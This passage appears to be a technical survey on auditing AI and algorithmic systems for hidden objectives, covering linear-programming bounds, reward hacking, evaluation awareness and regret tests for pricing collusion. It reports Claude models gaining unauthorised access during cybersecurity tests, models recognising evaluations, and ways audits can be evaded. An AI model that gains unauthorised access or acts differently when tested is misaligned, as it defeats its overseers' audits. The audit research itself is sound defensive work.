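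Testing one named objective takes much less data than estimating the whole set. Lazzati and colleagues measure the observed policy's regret under an objective, rather than asking only whether the objective belongs to the set. In their example, a person who always eats a muffin values muffins at 1, cake at 0.99 and soup at −1. An objective that swaps the values of muffins and cake has a regret of only 0.01, while one that values soup at 1 and the others at −1 has a regret of 2. The exact feasible set excludes both, although the first is almost right. Their algorithm estimates the regret of any objective the auditor proposes, and when the features are known, the number of observations it needs does not depend on the number of states. An auditor who suspects that the delivery system is favouring commissions can therefore test that suspicion without mapping every other possibility, but the method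 can't suggest an objective that nobody has thought of.

Indivisible options make the audit computationally harder. Bulut and Ralphs ask whether any objective within a given distance of the estimate makes the observed choice optimal, and prove that this question is coNP-complete when some variables must be whole numbers. A short list of feasible alternatives can prove that the answer is no by ruling out every objective within that distance. A yes may have no short proof, because the auditor has to show that no feasible alternative is better. The reverse is true of the original problem, in its usual version, which asks whether any plan reaches a given value. One such plan proves a yes, but a no may have no short proof.

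The inverse problem is still not much harder than the original one, since Bulut and Ralphs's algorithm just solves the original problem repeatedly with different weights. Better methods for solving whole-number problems therefore help with both. If an AI agent can find the best plan for a given objective and prove that it is best, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Rybin's tests, an auditor can use it to find the alternative plans that rule out other objectives, without relying on a relaxation that would wrongly reject some objectives.

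## How far a hidden objective could have been served

An auditor may suspect a particular hidden objective, such as earning a commission on express parcels, and want to know how far the system could have served it. The auditor only has to count the express parcels if the records list every parcel. When records are incomplete, several behaviours may fit them, and a linear program can find the ones that serve the hidden objective best and worst.

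Let $d$ describe a behaviour, for example by the number of parcels of each kind or by visit frequencies, and let $D$ be the set of feasible behaviours. The hidden payoff is $h^Td$, where $h$ contains the weights of the suspected objective. Each recorded quantity, such as total profit, gives a linear equation in $d$. If $Gd=g$ collects these equations, then

$$\min_{d\in D,\;Gd=g}h^Td\;\le\;\text{hidden payoff}\;\le\;\max_{d\in D,\;Gd=g}h^Td.$$

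An auditor who knows only that the stated objective's value was at least $V$ replaces the equation with the inequality $r^Td\ge V$, where $r$ contains the stated objective's weights. The range covers everything the system could have done if there are no records, but it narrows to a single value if the records are complete, because only one $d$ fits them and the linear program adds nothing.

Suppose the delivery firm's records contain only the day's profit, $P$ hundred dollars. With $x$ hundred standard and $y$ hundred express parcels, the limit on sorting time gives

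$$y=\tfrac23(x+3y)-\tfrac13(2x+3y)\;\le\;\tfrac23\cdot 18-\tfrac13P=12-\tfrac P3.$$

Each extra 100 dollars of profit therefore lowers the ceiling by about 33 express parcels. The limit on van space gives a floor in the same way.

| Recorded profit (dollars) | Fewest express parcels | Most express parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 533 |
| 2,100 | 100 | 500 |
| 2,300 | 300 | 433 |
| 2,400 | 400 | 400 |

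A second record can narrow the range a great deal. An auditor who also knows that the firm sent 800 parcels on the day it earned 2,000 dollars can deduce that exactly 400 were express. A high minimum is not evidence of a hidden preference, because any system that earns 2,300 dollars has to send at least 300 express parcels, whatever its objective.

### Precedents in statistics and biology

Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski developed much of it from the late 1980s onwards. Suppose that 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of those say yes. The share of the whole population that would say yes is then between 48%, if all the nonrespondents would say no, and 68%, if they would all say yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would still leave a range 20 percentage points wide, because the uncertainty comes from the missing answers.

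In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used linear programs to find such ranges for medical trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment. They divided patients into 16 types, by whether they would take the treatment if assigned to it and if not, and whether they would recover with it and without it. Nobody can observe a patient's type, but the trial's results give linear equations in the share of patients of each type. The average effect of the treatment is also linear in those shares, so minimising and maximising it gives the range of average effects that fit the results.

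A method from biology is even closer to an audit. Models of a cell's metabolism often assume that the cell maximises its growth, subject to linear constraints that balance the production and consumption of each chemical. Many combinations of reaction rates may allow the same growth. Radhakrishnan Mahadevan and Christophe Schilling introduced flux variability analysis in 2003 to
 find the highest and lowest possible rate of each reaction while growth stays at or near its maximum. Growth corresponds to the stated objective, and each reaction's rate to a possible hidden one.

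### A vendor that benefits from task A

The agent in the earlier example has ten hours a day and can do either task A, worth 60, or tasks B and C together, worth 85. Suppose that the vendor secretly benefits whenever the agent does A, and that the operator's only record is an average showing that the agent's work was worth at least 80 a day. Let $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ be the shares of days on which the agent did A, B and C.

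A day with A is worth at least 25 less than the best possible day, and the average day is worth at most 5 less. The agent could therefore have done A on at most $5/25$, or 20%, of days. It can reach this limit by doing A on one day in five and B and C on the others. It may also never have done A.

The plain relaxation gives a much worse answer. It allows a fractional plan with all of A and four fifths of B, which is worth 96 and satisfies the limit on hours, so the ceiling on $x_A$ is a valid but useless 100%. No score could have lowered this ceiling, because the agent cannot average more than 85 and the fractional plan is worth more than that.

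Adding just one of the two cuts doesn't help either. If the auditor rules out A with B, the agent can still combine A with four fifths of C for a value of 92, and if the auditor rules out A with C, the plan worth 96 remains. With both cuts,

$$85\;\ge\;45(x_A+x_B)+40(x_A+x_C)\;=\;(60x_A+45x_B+40x_C)+25x_A\;\ge\;80+25x_A,$$

which restores the limit of 20%. The first cut did lower the ceiling on the stated value, so a relaxation that is improving for one purpose may remain useless for the other.

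The operator would not need the linear program if it had the agent's daily scores rather than only their average. The agent's five possible plans are worth 0, 40, 45, 60 and 85, so the daily scores would identify every day on which it did A. Partial records of the tasks can also help. For example, knowing that the agent completed C on 90% of days would show that it did A on at most 10%.

The same calculation works when earlier choices affect later ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies systems that maximise a reward while keeping certain costs within limits. Without the extra terms that some training methods add to the reward, this problem is a linear program in the visit frequencies. An auditor can maximise the hidden payoff instead of the reward and use the cost limit to enforce a minimum stated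 return.

In the two-state example, the stated rewards are 1 for staying, 0 for leaving and 3 for each step in the second state, and the best average return is 1.5 per step. Suppose the system earned an average of at least 1.4, and the hidden reward is 1 for each step it stays. If $q$ is the frequency of leaving, the average return is $1+q$ and the frequency of staying is $1-2q$. So $q$ is at least 0.4, and the hidden reward averages at most 0.2 per step. A system that leaves with probability 2/3 each time it is in the first state reaches this limit.

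That system would be hard to detect from its feasible reward set, the objectives that explain its behaviour. Because it mixes staying and leaving, its behaviour is exactly optimal only for objectives under which every policy is equally good. One of these is the hidden payoff plus twice the stated reward, which gives every policy a return of 3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under mild conditions, a solution to a constrained problem always maximises some such combination, although other policies may maximise it too.

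### When nobody has named the hidden objective

Without a suspect, the auditor can still ask how much freedom the stated objective leaves. The near-optimal set contains every behaviour whose stated value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\Bigl\{d\in D:\;\max_{d'\in D}r^Td'-r^Td\le\varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

This is the set that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses to decide whether a reward fits a demonstrator. Here the stated reward is fixed and the behaviour varies. If the set is small, every hidden objective has little room. To measure this, suppose that the hidden payoff of each action in each state is between 0 and 1. The most that any such objective can distinguish between behaviours $d$ and $d'$ is

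$$\frac12\sum_{s,a}\bigl|d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\bigr|.$$

The largest value of this distance within the near-optimal set therefore limits how far any hidden objective could have been served. Finding the most distant pair is not a linear programming problem, but an auditor can instead calculate the range of each visit frequency separately, as the biologists do. This takes two linear programs for each combination of state and action, and it shows where the system has the most freedom.

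A simpler calculation can sometimes limit how much the agent could have gained for the vendor. Every plan other than B and C loses at least 25, so an agent with an average loss of 5 can choose other plans on at most 20% of days. Whatever the vendor secretly wants, the agent can therefore gain at most 20% of the difference in value to the vendor between its favourite and least favourite plans, compared with using only B and C. In general, if the second-best plan loses $\Delta$ and the average loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent can depart from the best plan on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\Delta$ of occasions.

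This limit disappears when options tie. If task A were worth 85 instead of 60, the agent could do A every day and still maximise the stated objective. The vendor would get everything it wanted, and an auditor with the exact optimum would find no shortfall. Near-ties have the same effect once there is a tolerance. If A were worth 84, a tolerance of 5 would let the agent do A every day.

Ties are likely wherever the stated objective leaves something out. If an operator scores a shopping assistant only on whether the product meets the customer's requirements, all suitable products score the same, so the assistant could always recommend the same manufacturer without lowering its score. The auditor can count how often this happens, but a consistent pattern could also have an innocent explanation, such as a rule to take the first suitable product on an alphabetical list. Reversing the list would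 test that explanation. The operator could also record the manufacturer and require a balanced mix, which adds another linear constraint and directly limits the hidden payoff.

### When two objectives can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, however strict the tolerance, some conflict almost always remains between the stated objective and what people want. They consider a proxy reward, which the system optimises, and a true reward, which represents what its designer wants. The pair is hackable if some policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. The definition is symmetric, so it also applies to a stated objective and a hidden one.

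The central theorem of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concerns any set of policies that has volume, meaning that it contains some policy along with all sufficiently small changes to it. Two rewards are unhackable on a set if no move from one policy to another raises one return and lowers the other. On a set with volume, this holds only if the rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Returns are linear in visit frequencies, so each reward has a fixed direction in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, there is a direction in which one return rises and the other falls, and a set with volume contains policies that differ in that direction. The near-optimal set has volume for every positive tolerance, so the theorem applies to it.

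The LP range helps show how serious the conflict between the operator and the vendor is, which the theorem does not measure. Reducing the tolerance for the three-task agent from 5 to 0.5 lowers the limit on task A from 20% of days to 2%. The conflict can therefore become too small to matter, although it never disappears.

When there are only finitely many policies, a proxy reward can avoid conflict with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the proxy counts only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

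The conflict returns even with the first proxy when behaviour is averaged over many days. If one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every other day, the first has the higher proxy average, 0.6 against 0.5. But the second cleans 1.5 rooms a day for the owner, and the first only 0.6. An auditor who sees only averages faces this conflict even if the system never chooses at random on any particular day.

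*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem about finite lists. Skalse and colleagues had claimed that every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, as long as at least two policies have different visit frequencies. This fails when all the visit frequencies lie on one line, as in the two-state example, where $q$ determines them all. Every return there rises with $q$, falls with it or stays constant, so any two rewards whose returns vary with $q$ rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

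The paper also proves a similar result about errors in a model of the environment. Two models conflict if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Such conflicts are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and limiting the comparison to a finite list of policies does not generally prevent them. An auditor who calculates returns with a slightly wrong model may therefore rank some policies incorrectly. However, the paper gives a safe planning horizon within which no pair is misranked by more than a chosen amount.

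Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts a conflict between two policies even if no training process would find them, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

### Goodhart's law over visit frequencies

Whether training finds the conflict between the proxy and true rewards depends on the path it takes. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it using the geometry of the linear program for visit frequencies. Suppose a system always moves in the available direction that increases its proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, both returns improve while the path first crosses the interior of the feasible set. When the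 path reaches a boundary it has to turn, and from there the proxy return may keep improving while the true return falls.

For example, suppose the delivery firm's stated objective is still 2 dollars for a standard parcel and 3 for an express one, but its owner really values them at 1 and 5. A system that starts with empty vans and moves in the direction that raises the stated objective fastest adds two standard parcels for every three express ones until it runs out of sorting time, at about 327 standard and 491 express. It then moves along the sorting-time limit, replacing express parcels with standard ones, until it reaches 600 standard and 400 express.

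| Point on the path | Stated value (dollars) | True value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty vans | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting time runs out | 2,127 | 2,782 |
| Best stated plan | 2,400 | 2,600 |

Karwowski and colleagues also found where such a system should stop. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the stated and true rewards, after removing any parts of them that no policy can affect. A move is certain not to reduce the true return only if the stated return rises per unit of distance by at least $\sin\theta$ times the length of the stated reward vector. In the example, the vector $(2,3)$ has length 3.61 and the angle is 22.4 degrees, so the threshold is 1.37. The first stretch gains 3.61 per unit and the second gains 0.95, so the system should stop when it reaches the edge.

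If the stated objective had been the true one, stopping there out of caution would have given up 273 dollars, or 11% of the achievable profit.

Experiments used randomly generated rewards in four types of small environment, with 30,400 combinations of settings. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Stopping early prevented the fall every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also depends on $\theta$, the developer's assumed limit on how far the true reward is from the stated one. If the true reward is further away than that, stopping early may not prevent the fall, and there may be no reason to believe any particular limit for a hidden objective that nobody has identified.

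*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a simpler pattern in a more restricted setting, where a single number controls the output distribution by setting how strongly the system optimises the proxy. As that number increases, under general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. If it has risen and begun to fall, optimising the proxy harder will not raise it again.

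### Staying close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that almost no realistic proxy is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. It compares policies to one base policy, such as ordinary human driving, rather than comparing all policies with each other. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

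Penalising departures from the base policy's visit frequencies provably guarantees a minimum improvement in true return. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language model training, this penalty also prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on differences in action probabilities.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over every true reward with a given correlation $\rho$ to the proxy. Both rewards are in standard deviations from their average under the base policy. If $m$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, its improvement in true reward is at least

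$$\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the visit frequencies have moved from those of the base policy. This assumes that the new policy goes only where the base policy went.

Suppose an assistant gives four kinds of answer equally often. The proxy scores two kinds as $+1$ and two as $-1$, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.8. If a new version divides its answers evenly between the two kinds scored $+1$, then $m=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, so its true reward must improve by at least 0.8. If it always gives the same one of those two kinds, its proxy score is identical, but $\chi^2$ is 3 and the bound is $0.8-0.6\sqrt2\approx-0.05$. This version may be slightly worse than the original assistant, because the two kinds can differ in ways the proxy doesn't measure and it may always give the worse one.

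When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, Liu and colleagues can also identify the weights under which a given policy performs worst. An auditor could use these weights to find hidden objectives worth investigating, but only among features someone has already measured. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. But neither method provides information about rewards where the base policy never goes, and the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

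### Conduct outside the log

An audit has the same weakness, since a log may not include everything the system did. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of conduct is missing, that the hidden payoff per session is between 0 and $H$, and that the LP range for the logged sessions has an upper end of $u$. Then

$$\text{average hidden payoff}\;\le\;(1-\alpha)u+\alpha H\;\le\;u+\alpha H.$$

If a share $\alpha$ of the agent's conduct is missing from the log, the ceiling rises by at most $\alpha$ times the largest hidden payoff. This is Manski's calculation for people who don't answer a survey. If the operator recorded the value of the three-task agent's work on only 90% of days, and the average on those days was at least 80, the agent may have done A on up to 28% of all days, made up of 18% in the log and the 10% missing from it.

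A complete log may be too large to review, so an auditor may examine a random sample of sessions. If the system deviates from its stated objective in a share $p$ of sessions, the probability of seeing no deviation in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p\approx 3/n$. An auditor who finds no deviation in 10,000 sessions can say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below about 0.03%.

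A system with a million sessions a day could deviate in 300 of them. The 0.03% limit also assumes that the reviewers recognise every deviation. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. Even a low rate can matter if $H$ is very large. If one session in 3,000 could transfer 3 million dollars to the vendor, the average could be 1,000 dollars per session.

Rare situations may not appear in the sample. If a situation arises once in 100,000 sessions, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The auditor would have to search for such sessions or create them, and would then need a separate bound for each kind of situation.

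The value of $\alpha$ may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search for relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. A statistical bound based on the first scan would not have covered the missing set, however large the sample.

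### Models that recognise a test

The 0.03% limit also depends on the system behaving in the audit as it does in deployment. This is a reasonable assumption for a pricing formula, but less so for a language model that can recognise a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one test discussed in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

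A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's guidance asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and a model that did so would cause no problem for the bound. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure from the company's audit of the same model. In 43% of transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The model may have become more careful, less careful or different in some harmless way.

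An auditor can include this uncertainty in the bound. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of conduct that could differ between the audit and deployment. Then

$$\text{hidden payoff in deployment}\;\le\;\text{hidden payoff in the audit}+\delta H.$$

If nothing is known about $\delta$, it must be taken as 1, and the audit sets no limit. The 43% is not an estimate of $\delta$, because the judge may be wrong and the audit's scenarios may differ from real use. Even if $\delta$ were known to be 0.43, the ceiling would be at least 43% of $H$, so the 0.03% from sampling would hardly matter.

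Counting only the sessions in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test would still give an unreliable limit, because those sessions would not be a random sample and might consist mostly of simple tasks. The limit would also be higher. If the 96% applied to an audit of 10,000 sessions, 400 would remain, and finding no deviation in those would give a limit of about 0.75%, which is 25 times the limit from all 10,000.

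If the operator can provide sessions from real use, it is better to sample those, because the auditor no longer has to assume that a test resembles deployment. The limit of $3/n$ then applies to the period and users the sample came from.

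## Audits of deployed pricing and bidding algorithms

An auditor of a bidding or pricing algorithm can often work from records of real use, and the system's options are a list of possible bids or prices. An advertiser that values each click at $v$ and pays $C$ for $P$ clicks makes a profit of $vP-C$. A seller with a cost of $c$ per unit that sells $x$ units at price $p$ makes $(p-c)x$. Each profit is linear in one unknown, $v$ or $c$, so comparing the chosen bid or price with any alternative gives a linear constraint on that unknown.

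A hidden objective can change this number. For example, if an agency earns a 50-cent commission per click, its software may bid as if each click were worth 50 cents more to the advertiser than it is.

### Values that fit a bidding record

The clearest real case comes from the auctions search engines use to sell advertising space. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studied these auctions with data from Microsoft's Bing. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the auction ranks them by their bid multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its position. The search engine has everyone's bids, so it can calculate how many clicks an advertiser would have won with a different bid, and at what cost, assuming that competitors' bids stay the same.

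Regret here is measured against the best fixed bid in hindsight. Let $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$ be the changes in average clicks and cost if the advertiser had bid $b'$ throughout. A value $v$ and a regret $\varepsilon$ fit the record if

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\;\le\;\Delta C(b')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every alternative bid }b'.$$

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all such pairs the rationalisable set. Each inequality is linear in $v$ and $\varepsilon$, so if two pairs satisfy it, any weighted average of them does too. The set is therefore convex, so the values that fit a given level of regret form an interval.

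Suppose a system won 100 clicks in a week for $100. A higher fixed bid would have won 150 clicks for $190, and a lower one 60 clicks for $44. The 50 extra clicks would have cost $1.80 each, and giving up 40 clicks would have saved $1.40 each, so a system with no regret values a click at between $1.40 and $1.80. If the auditor allows $10 of regret for the week, the range widens to between $1.15 and $2.00.

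Some bidding records are not consistent with any value per click unless the auditor allows for some regret. If the 50 extra clicks had cost only 60 dollars, a click would have to be worth at most 1.20 dollars and at least 1.40 dollars, which is impossible. The auditor would have to allow at least 4.44 dollars of regret, and at that level the only value that fits would be 1.29 dollars per click.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to one week of data from nine accounts in the same industry. The accounts changed their bids up to several times an hour, which suggests that algorithms were setting them. Bids are in whole cents, so the researchers could check every possible fixed bid up to a maximum. For each listing, an advertisement paired with a keyword, they chose the value with the lowest relative regret, meaning the share of the best fixed bid's profit that the advertiser failed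 to earn.

In a typical account, bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value. Bidding below value is normal in this kind of auction, where bidding the full value is not generally the best strategy. About 30% of listings fitted some value with almost no regret. For the rest, the lowest relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the algorithms were still learning how to bid on many of these listings, and one of their examples with higher regret came from a period when the bid was rising.

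The 40% depends on how the researchers chose a single value from each set. In the example above, if the average bid was 1.20 dollars, a value of 1.40 dollars would mean shading of 14%, and a value of 1.80 dollars would mean 33%. The data did not include the advertisers' actual values, so nobody could check the estimates against them. The method assumes each value stayed the same all week, and the researchers suspect this assumption was wrong for a few listings where the advertiser appeared to bid more than a click was worth.

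### What the inferred value may contain

Suppose the advertiser in the example says that a click is worth 1 dollar. At that value, the system made no profit, while the lower bid would have made 16 dollars. If the system had no regret under its own objective, it acted as if each click were worth 40 to 80 cents more than the advertiser says. A commission of that amount per click would explain the difference, but so would the advertiser understating the value of a click.

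A limited budget has the opposite effect. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ on spending, the system maximises $vP-(1+\mu)C$, so it bids as if it had no budget limit and valued a click at only $v/(1+\mu)$. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the interval of 1.40 to 1.80 dollars corresponds to true values between 2.10 and 2.70 dollars. A budget limit could cancel out the effect of a commission, so that the inferred value looks like an honest bidder's.

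Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, found a similar ambiguity in simulated auctions. Algorithms that spread a limited budget over many auctions kept their bids low, which looked like collusion in the outcome data. The remedies differ, because making the winner pay its own bid instead of the second-highest bid increased revenue from bidders with limited budgets but reduced revenue from contextual bandits, algorithms that learn which bids work best in which circumstances. An auction platform that mistakes the effects of a limited budget for collusion may therefore make its revenue problem worse.

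### Regret as a sign of collusion

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level to increase their joint profit. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that petrol prices in Germany rose substantially after both firms in a duopoly switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

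A colluding seller usually has regret, meaning it could have earned more by undercutting its rivals if their prices had stayed the same. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore treat a seller as plausibly non-collusive if, for some plausible cost, its prices were close to the best response to the market it faced. The auditor needs only that seller's records. A colluding seller's stated objective is its own profit, and its hidden objective is the group's joint profit.

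They use a stronger measure than regret against the best fixed price. Calibrated regret asks, for each price the seller posted, how much it would have gained by always posting some other price instead. Let $x^t(p)$ be the demand at price $p$ in round $t$, and let $u^t(p)=(p-c)\,x^t(p)$ be the profit. If the algorithm draws its price from the probabilities $\pi^t$, its calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

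$$R(c)=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\bigl[u^t(\sigma(p))-u^t(p)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price. Best-in-hindsight regret requires the same replacement for all of them.

The difference between best-in-hindsight regret and calibrated regret matters when a seller knows something about its customers. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' valuations of their goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers charge 0.66, except that the lower-cost seller recognises buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.30. That seller earns an average of 0.178 per buyer. The best fixed price would have earned 0.177, so its best-in-hindsight regret is negative, because the profit from recognising low-value buyers more than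 offsets the loss from colluding. Its calibrated regret is positive, because replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the low price would have earned 0.191.

Best-in-hindsight regret can fail to detect prices above the competitive level even when neither seller has such information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller uses any of a common family of learning algorithms that mostly choose whichever price would have earned the most so far. The other seller can manipulate this algorithm into charging more than the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, yet the best-in-hindsight regret of both approaches zero. This cannot happen with calibrated regret, because if it approaches zero for every seller, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium,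 in which no seller can gain by deviating from the price it is about to charge.

A seller can also fail the audit because it prices badly. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a seller that wants profit has little reason to use a bad one.

### Finding the most favourable cost

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost. Suppose a hotel charges 60 dollars for a room and 30% of the people who see this price book one. At 50 dollars, 40% would book, and at 70 dollars, 18% would. If a booking costs the hotel $c$ dollars, it would gain $2-0.1c$ dollars per person who sees the price by switching to 50 dollars and $0.12c-5.4$ by switching to 70. Its regret is the larger of these two numbers, or zero if both are negative.

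| Assumed cost (dollars) | Regret per visitor (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.50 |
| 20 to 45 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.60 |

As a function of the cost, the regret consists of straight segments and is convex, because it is the largest of several linear functions. The same is true when the seller posts many prices. Let $R_{p,q}(c)$ be the average gain from replacing price $p$ with price $q$, counting only the rounds in which the seller charged $p$, or in proportion to the probability of charging it. This gain is linear in $c$. Calibrated regret adds up the largest gain for each $p$, so minimising it over the costs that the auditor considers plausible is a linear program:

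$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad &\sum_p z_p\\ \text{subject to}\quad &z_p\ge R_{p,q}(c)\quad\text{for all prices }p\text{ and }q,\\ &\underline{c}\le c\le\overline{c}.\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, each $z_p$ equals the largest gain from replacing $p$, and $c$ is the cost that gives the seller the lowest regret. The audit uses this lowest regret because any cost in the range could be the true one.

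### Prices the seller never charged

An auctioneer can calculate what another bid would have won, but a seller normally learns only how much it sold at the price it charged. If the algorithm chooses prices at random, the auditor can estimate demand at other prices. For example, if the algorithm charged 50 dollars with a probability of 5%, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times to estimate how much the seller would have sold by always charging 50 dollars. This estimate is correct on average.

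The 2024 version of the audit required every price to have some chance of appearing in every round. The 2025 version allows sellers to avoid some prices, but assumes that demand at those prices would have been as high as possible. Since demand never rises with price, demand at an avoided price can be at most what it is at the next lower price that the seller might have charged. If there is no lower one, the auditor assumes that everybody would buy. These assumptions give the pessimistic regret, which is the highest calibrated regret that fits the record.

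If the hotel always charged 60 dollars and its allowed prices went up to 100, the auditor could not rule out that the 30% of visitors who booked would also have booked at 100. The pessimistic regret would then be at least 12 dollars per visitor whatever the cost. The hotel could lower this figure by occasionally trying other prices.

Hartline and colleagues prove a guarantee for this test. Let $r$ be the regret that a seller may have, $k$ the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, and $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability with which the algorithm charges any price that it might charge. The number of rounds must satisfy

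$$T\;\ge\;2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac1{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2.$$

With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the test passes a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most $r$ and fails a seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every allowed cost. With ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 5%, $r=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.05$, these guarantees require about 293 million rounds. Hartline and colleagues therefore consider the test more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

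The test evaluates only what a seller actually did, so a seller that secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm can pass if the coin selects the competitive one. A test on invented inputs, however, could miss collusion that occurs only in the real market. The 2024 paper compares this danger to the Volkswagen case, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

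### Collusion that looks like high costs

In the hotel example, allowing too wide a range of costs can make the audit inconclusive. If the hotel's true cost is 10 dollars and the auditor knows that no booking costs more than 15 dollars, the regret is at least 50 cents. If the auditor allows costs of up to 20 dollars, the regret can be zero, and the same record is consistent with perfect competition.

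To test whether ordinary algorithms can produce this result, Hartline and colleagues simulated the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, this time giving neither seller special knowledge of the buyers. Both sellers used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn. Each was given its true cost, chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95, and explored at random 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the million-round simulation 100 times.

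| | Seller with cost 0.1 | Seller with cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable competitive equilibrium: price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Profit per round | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Usual result of Q-learning: price | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Profit per round | 0.169 | 0.122 |

The seller with a cost of 0.1 had an estimated regret of about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag this seller, but one who allowed costs of up to 0.3 would let it pass. Better demand data would not solve the problem, because the regret was low at an assumed cost of 0.25 even when the researchers used the exact demand. For a seller with that cost, 0.60 is in fact the best of the 19 prices when its rival charges 0.65.

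These figures leave out the formal test's margin for statistical error. With 19 prices and so little exploration, that margin would be about 150 after a million rounds at $\alpha=0.05$. No price exceeds 1, so no seller could pass, whether competitive or not. The simulation therefore shows that cost and collusion are hard to tell apart, but not that the formal test would have passed a colluding seller.

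A bound on a hidden objective is only as good as the outside limits on the other unknowns. More rounds reduce the statistical error but cannot show whether the cost was 0.10 or 0.25. To determine that, an auditor needs invoices, an engineering estimate or the costs of similar firms. If another company supplies the pricing algorithm, Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring it to record the cost each seller entered. That would help in the simulated case, where the sellers entered their true costs, but a seller could enter a false cost to deceive the auditor.

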